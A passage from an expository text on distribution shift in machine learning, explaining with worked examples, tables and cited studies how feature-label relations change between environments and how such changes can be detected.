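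Large pretrained models make the comparison harder to interpret. A network pretrained on a huge image collection may have seen pictures much like the target's, so its accuracy on the target would reflect that exposure as well as the training method. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore recommends pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and testing on several target domains. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen criticises a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. Using the same approach on Civil Comments, a dataset of two million public comments from news sites, his team also found spurious correlations in text.

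In a 2019 study that Stanford HAI describes, a model learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them. Relying on the tube raises accuracy in a dataset where most of these patients already have one. Patients who haven't yet been diagnosed don't have the tube, and the prediction matters most for them.

Nastl and Hardt say it is up to proponents of causal methods to provide real datasets where the methods succeed. They name two candidate tasks, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for unplanned events that changed the correlations, such as a pandemic.

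## Cases where no feature has a stable relation to the label

The assumption that some stable feature predicts well fails when every feature that predicts well changes its relation to the label between source and target. This differs from missing support overlap, and from picking a feature that is stable only across the sources, because a good stable feature may still exist in those cases. If none of the features in a benchmark's data is stable, the benchmark can't be used to measure how well a stable feature predicts.

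### The label changes its meaning

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, looked for medical outcomes that a model from the previous year predicted worse than a newly trained one. One was a low kidney filtration rate. Between 2017 and 2018, many laboratories in the data switched from calculating this rate with the MDRD formula to using the CKD-EPI formula, and the data record the two results under different codes. A model trained in 2017 to predict a low MDRD result could correctly predict poor kidney function in 2018 and still count as wrong, because the result now appeared under the CKD-EPI code.

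No patient feature could have prevented this, because the same patient now got a different label. Ji and colleagues classify the case as label shift, but the probability of the label given the patient's record changes too. They could repair the label only because someone had found out what had happened to the codes. They counted a low value under any of the six relevant codes as positive, and the models from 2017 and 2018 then did equally well on 2018 data.

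Labels can also differ between places. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting which households receive food stamps. Each US state has its own eligibility rules, so two households with identical records can have different labels if they live in different states.

### A relevant variable is missing

Suppose φ = 1 means that a patient has a persistent cough, and U = 1 means that the patient smokes, which the hospital doesn't record. Among coughing patients, 90% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers have a certain disease, at every hospital. At the source hospital 80% of the coughing patients smoke, and at the target hospital 20% do. Then

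P_s(Y = 1 given φ = 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80%

P_t(Y = 1 given φ = 1) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%.

A predictor that answers "ill" for every coughing patient is wrong 20% of the time in the source and 50% of the time in the target. The disease affects smokers and non-smokers exactly as before, so no mechanism has changed. The 30-point drop in accuracy is the difference in illness rate between coughing smokers and coughing non-smokers (0.9 − 0.4) multiplied by the change in the share of smokers among coughing patients (0.8 − 0.2). A hidden variable therefore does harm only if it both affects the label among cases with the same feature value and changes in frequency among those cases between source and target.

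If the hospital recorded smoking, the probability of illness given both coughing and smoking would be the same in the source and the target. The best predictor would predict "ill" for coughing smokers and "healthy" for coughing non-smokers, with an error of 16% in the source and 34% in the target. The error still rises because non-smokers are harder to classify, as faint shadows were at the clinics.

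Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found a case of this kind in US census data. A model trained in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. To locate the problem, they trained a separate model on each place and fitted a small decision tree to show where the two models disagreed. They disagreed most about college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Since Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, Liu and colleagues suspected that language mattered and added each person's English proficiency from the census database. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota, so the missing variable may differ between targets.

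In medicine, the missing variable was often never measured. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists unrecorded genomic alterations and differing standards of care among the reasons patients with the same recorded data have different outcomes at different centres.

A proxy for the hidden variable can help. Suppose an insurer's list of smokers is right for 90% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers, whatever their health. Among coughing patients on the list, the probability of disease falls from 89% in the source to 75% in the target, and among those not on it, from 55% to 41%. Each drop is 14 points, compared with 30 without the list. A classifier trained on the source would still classify both groups as ill, so its error rate would be no lower, but its predicted probabilities would be closer to the true ones.

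The insurer's list neither causes the disease nor results from it. Reddy and colleagues use this kind of argument to explain why models with all features did better than models with only causal ones in Nastl and Hardt's experiments. Their claim that adding such an informative feature always reduces the change in the label rule is too strong. The background of the animal photographs is a counterexample if it and the animal have a common cause, such as where the photographer went. The label rule is then stable given shape alone but not given shape and background together.

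Unlabelled data can sometimes supply a proxy for the hidden variable. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the label rose with the feature within every environment, but a hidden variable gave a regression on the pooled data a negative slope. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean, to the regression corrected the sign. This worked because the hidden variable had shifted the inputs as well as the labels. Smoking, in the example above, might not shift the inputs.

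### The instrument changes the feature

If a new scanner reads two units higher than the old one, a reading of 10 now means what 8 used to mean. P(Y | reading) has changed even though the disease is the same. Subtracting two units fixes this if someone knows the offset. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses two datasets with differences that are harder to correct. In tissue images from several hospitals, scanners and staining protocols change the colours and textures. In heart disease records, the hospitals follow different measurement conventions and also have different patients, so a fall in accuracy there can't be attributed to measurement alone.

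Insurance claims are also a way to measure illness, and the pandemic changed how reliably they did so. Ji and colleagues found fewer claims in 2020 for diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, but more prescriptions for drugs that mainly treat these conditions. People were probably as ill as before but skipped routine visits, so a record without a diabetes claim became weaker evidence that the patient didn't have diabetes. Ji and colleagues tried selecting features that had shifted less and filling in important missing ones, but neither approach solved the problem.

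### Predictions that change behaviour

Using a model can also change the relation between the features and the label. Suppose 60% of patients with a high risk score deteriorate. A hospital starts showing the score to its staff, who treat these patients early, and now only 30% deteriorate. The hospital could not have learned this new relation from data collected before the launch. Retraining doesn't solve the problem, because the new model learns that these patients are at lower risk. If staff then stop treating them early, 60% will deteriorate again. To measure the risk without early treatment, the hospital would have to withhold it from some high-risk patients.

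Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, list changes in user behaviour among the causes of a changed label rule. In the insurance data, the label rule changed because Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, stopped covering consultations for hospital inpatients. Ji and colleagues report that the share of patients with congestive heart failure who received a consultation fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019, compared with a fall from 0.52% to 0.35% among all patients. Heart failure had been a good predictor of a consultation largely because many of these patients were on Medicare. A model whose scores decide who gets a service could cause the same kind of change.

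### Stable information that is too weak

Sometimes a stable feature exists but predicts poorly. In 2016, the share of patients who received nursing care within three months rose from 0.35% to 0.89%. Among those who had left a nursing facility in the previous 30 days, it rose from 16% to 55%. A model that used only features with a steadier relation to the outcome would lose recent discharge, one of its most informative features. Ji and colleagues call this the general difficulty with selecting stable features in health data.

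Another option is to keep the feature and correct the predictions by multiplying each one by the ratio of the new frequency to the old. This requires few new labels because the ratio depends on only a few features. For recently discharged patients the ratio is 55/16, or about 3.4, so a predicted probability of 40% would become 138%. The correction is valid only under assumptions that Ji and colleagues consider unlikely to hold in healthcare.

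Features chosen for being causal can be both weak and unstable. Reddy and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on eight tabular datasets. With only causal features, accuracy fell 11.3 points, from 81.2% in the source to 69.9% in the target. With all features, it fell 8.2 points, from 85.2% to 77.0%. Unmeasured causes are one possible reason the causal features did worse.

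### How often the label rule changes

To measure how common such changes are, one has to separate them from changes in the inputs. Liu and colleagues did this with a method by Cai and colleagues, which needs labelled data from both environments. It compares the predictor's errors on a "shared" input distribution with density proportional to

p_s(x) · p_t(x) / (p_s(x) + p_t(x)),

which is high only where both environments have many cases. A classifier that tells source inputs from target inputs supplies the weights that turn each dataset into a sample from this distribution. The difference in error between the two reweighted datasets is due to the label rule, and the rest of the fall in performance is due to the inputs.

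In the earlier example of dense and faint shadows, suppose that the share of patients with faint shadows who are ill also rises from 30% to 40% at the target clinic.

| Inputs | Label rule | Error | Increase and its cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 4.8% | – |
| Shared | Source | 8.6% | 3.8 points, inputs |
| Shared | Target | 11.0% | 2.4 points, label rule |
| Target | Target | 24.8% | 13.8 points, inputs |

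If the label rule had not changed, the target clinic's error would have been 18.8%, so the change added 6 points. The method attributes only 2.4 points to the change, because faint shadows make up 24% of the shared distribution but 60% of the target. Its percentages therefore depend on the choice of shared distribution. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible, and report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice.

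Liu and colleagues applied the method to five datasets. Three use US census data on income, moving house and public health insurance. The other two cover the severity of road accidents and the length of taxi rides. They trained more than 86,000 models with 22 algorithms. The table shows the seven pairs of environments they chose to represent different kinds of shift. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in the models' target accuracy that their source accuracy explains.

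| Task | Source → target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to the label rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
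| Health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Younger → older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially, by changing the mix of ages within California, because they found so few natural cases where the inputs were mainly responsible. A model's source accuracy predicts its target accuracy well in the last two rows, where the label rule matters least, but poorly in the other five.

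In 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, a change in the label rule accounted for over half of the fall. The same paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. The paper reports 169 such pairs, which is also the total number it considers, so the real number is probably smaller. A 2025 revision by Liu and colleagues covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, and changes in the label rule are still the most common kind of shift.

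These figures come from tables of economic and traffic data. Liu and colleagues expect fewer such changes in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what determines the label. A census record, by contrast, leaves out much of what determines a person's income.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) examines a contest in which thousands of participants struggled to predict the transition temperatures of enzymes from unfamiliar families. It too attributes the failure to large differences in the label rule between families, based on measurements with 60 families as the source and 120 as targets. Its estimator compares the individual labels of paired source and target cases, so it counts some label noise as a change in the rule. For example, two cow-shaped animals from identical environments would have different labels 18% of the time, even though the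 rule is the same. The paper proves a limit on this error and shows that the error disappears when the input determines the label exactly.

The insurance study indicates roughly how often models go out of date for any reason, including changes in the inputs. Ji and colleagues tested 1,010 combinations of outcome and year between 2015 and 2020. In 9.7% of them, the previous year's model did significantly worse than a new one on the whole population, and 62 of these 98 cases were in 2020. In 93.0% of the combinations, they found some subgroup for which the older model did worse. The definition of a subgroup could include the outcome itself, so doctors could not always have recognised the affected patients in advance.

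Newer models still have this problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine models pretrained for tabular data on three datasets with real shifts. All nine did worse under shift, with gaps between 0.003 and 0.060.

### What a test can detect

With labels from two environments, a user can test whether the label rule is the same in both. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, trains two classifiers to predict which dataset a case came from. One uses only the input, and the other also uses the label. If the label rule is the same, the label doesn't improve the second classifier's predictions. With equal numbers of coughing patients from the two hospitals, the first classifier does no better than chance, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. Adding the diagnosis lowers the best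 achievable loss to 0.642, so the label rule differs between the hospitals.

Across 202 pairs of datasets, this difference in loss perfectly separated changes in the label rule from changes in the inputs. Training a model on one dataset and testing it on the other did worse, because a model can fail on unfamiliar inputs even if the label rule is the same. But if the inputs alone reveal which dataset a case came from, the label adds no information about the dataset, and the difference is zero however much the rule has changed. Oda therefore treats a small difference as inconclusive when the two datasets' inputs are easy to tell apart.

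Other tests look for the part of the data where the label rule has changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests for subgroups harmed by a change in the inputs or the label rule. An expert sets the minimum subgroup size and severity of harm beforehand. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) traces the change to a few features while limiting the false discovery rate. It finds that in tabular data, a change involving few features often explains the loss of performance well. In such cases the remaining features may still be usable.

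All of these tests can reject invariance between labelled environments. Passing one means only that any difference was too small to detect with the available data. It doesn't show whether invariance holds in an environment that wasn't tested.

Without target labels, it is generally impossible to reject the assumption that a feature's relation to the label is stable. Suppose the source and target hospitals have the same share of coughing patients. The unlabelled data then look the same whether 80% or 50% of the target hospital's coughing patients are ill. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the relation is stable will therefore also raise an alarm only 5% of the time when it has changed, however many unlabelled patients the data include. Unlabelled data can contradict a stronger assumption, such as class-conditional invariance, but only if that assumption restricts the distribution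 of the inputs.

Past experience can still suggest how large the hidden change might be. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) studied two projects that repeated experiments in new populations. Differences in the participants' recorded characteristics explained little of the difference in results, but the size of those differences helped predict the size of the unexplained part. This is an empirical pattern, and a new target need not follow it.

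Labels may also arrive late. Ji and colleagues predict whether an outcome will occur in the next three months, so a hospital would have to wait three months to confirm a negative label.

### What a few target labels add

A small random sample of labelled target cases can reveal what unlimited unlabelled data can't. If a share p̂ of n labelled coughing patients are ill, an approximate 95% confidence interval for P_t(Y = 1 given φ = 1) is

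p̂ ± 1.96 · √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n].

Assume that the source is large enough for its 80% to be practically exact.

| Labelled coughing patients in the target | Ill | 95% interval | Can the rule still be 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 19% to 81% | Yes |
| 20 | 10 | 28% to 72% | No |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% | No |
| 100 | 80 | 72% to 88% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 800 | 77.5% to 82.5% | Yes |

Twenty labels are enough to reject an unchanged rule if half of the patients are healthy. The fourth row makes a fall of much more than eight points unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the rule is stable. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels.

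The hospital can choose which patients to label based on whether they cough, because that doesn't affect the probability of illness given a cough. If 5% of its patients cough, it can select 100 of them from its records instead of labelling about 2,000 random patients to find that many. It can't choose based on who returned for a follow-up visit, because patients who return may be ill more often than those who don't.

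Labels for a random sample of all target patients also bound the target risk directly, without assuming invariance. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier to bound the source error, applies to a target sample too if the predictor was fixed beforehand. With 95% confidence, the error rate on 100 cases is within 13.6 points of the true rate, and about 2,050 cases reduce this margin to 3 points. If the predictor makes no mistakes on 100 cases, its true error rate is at most about 3%.

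The same labels can improve the model. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data for five standard methods. Choosing all 250 from the group where the label rule had changed most raised accuracy more than choosing them at random. But they had already used labelled Puerto Rican data to find that group, so this approach needed more than 250 labels in total.
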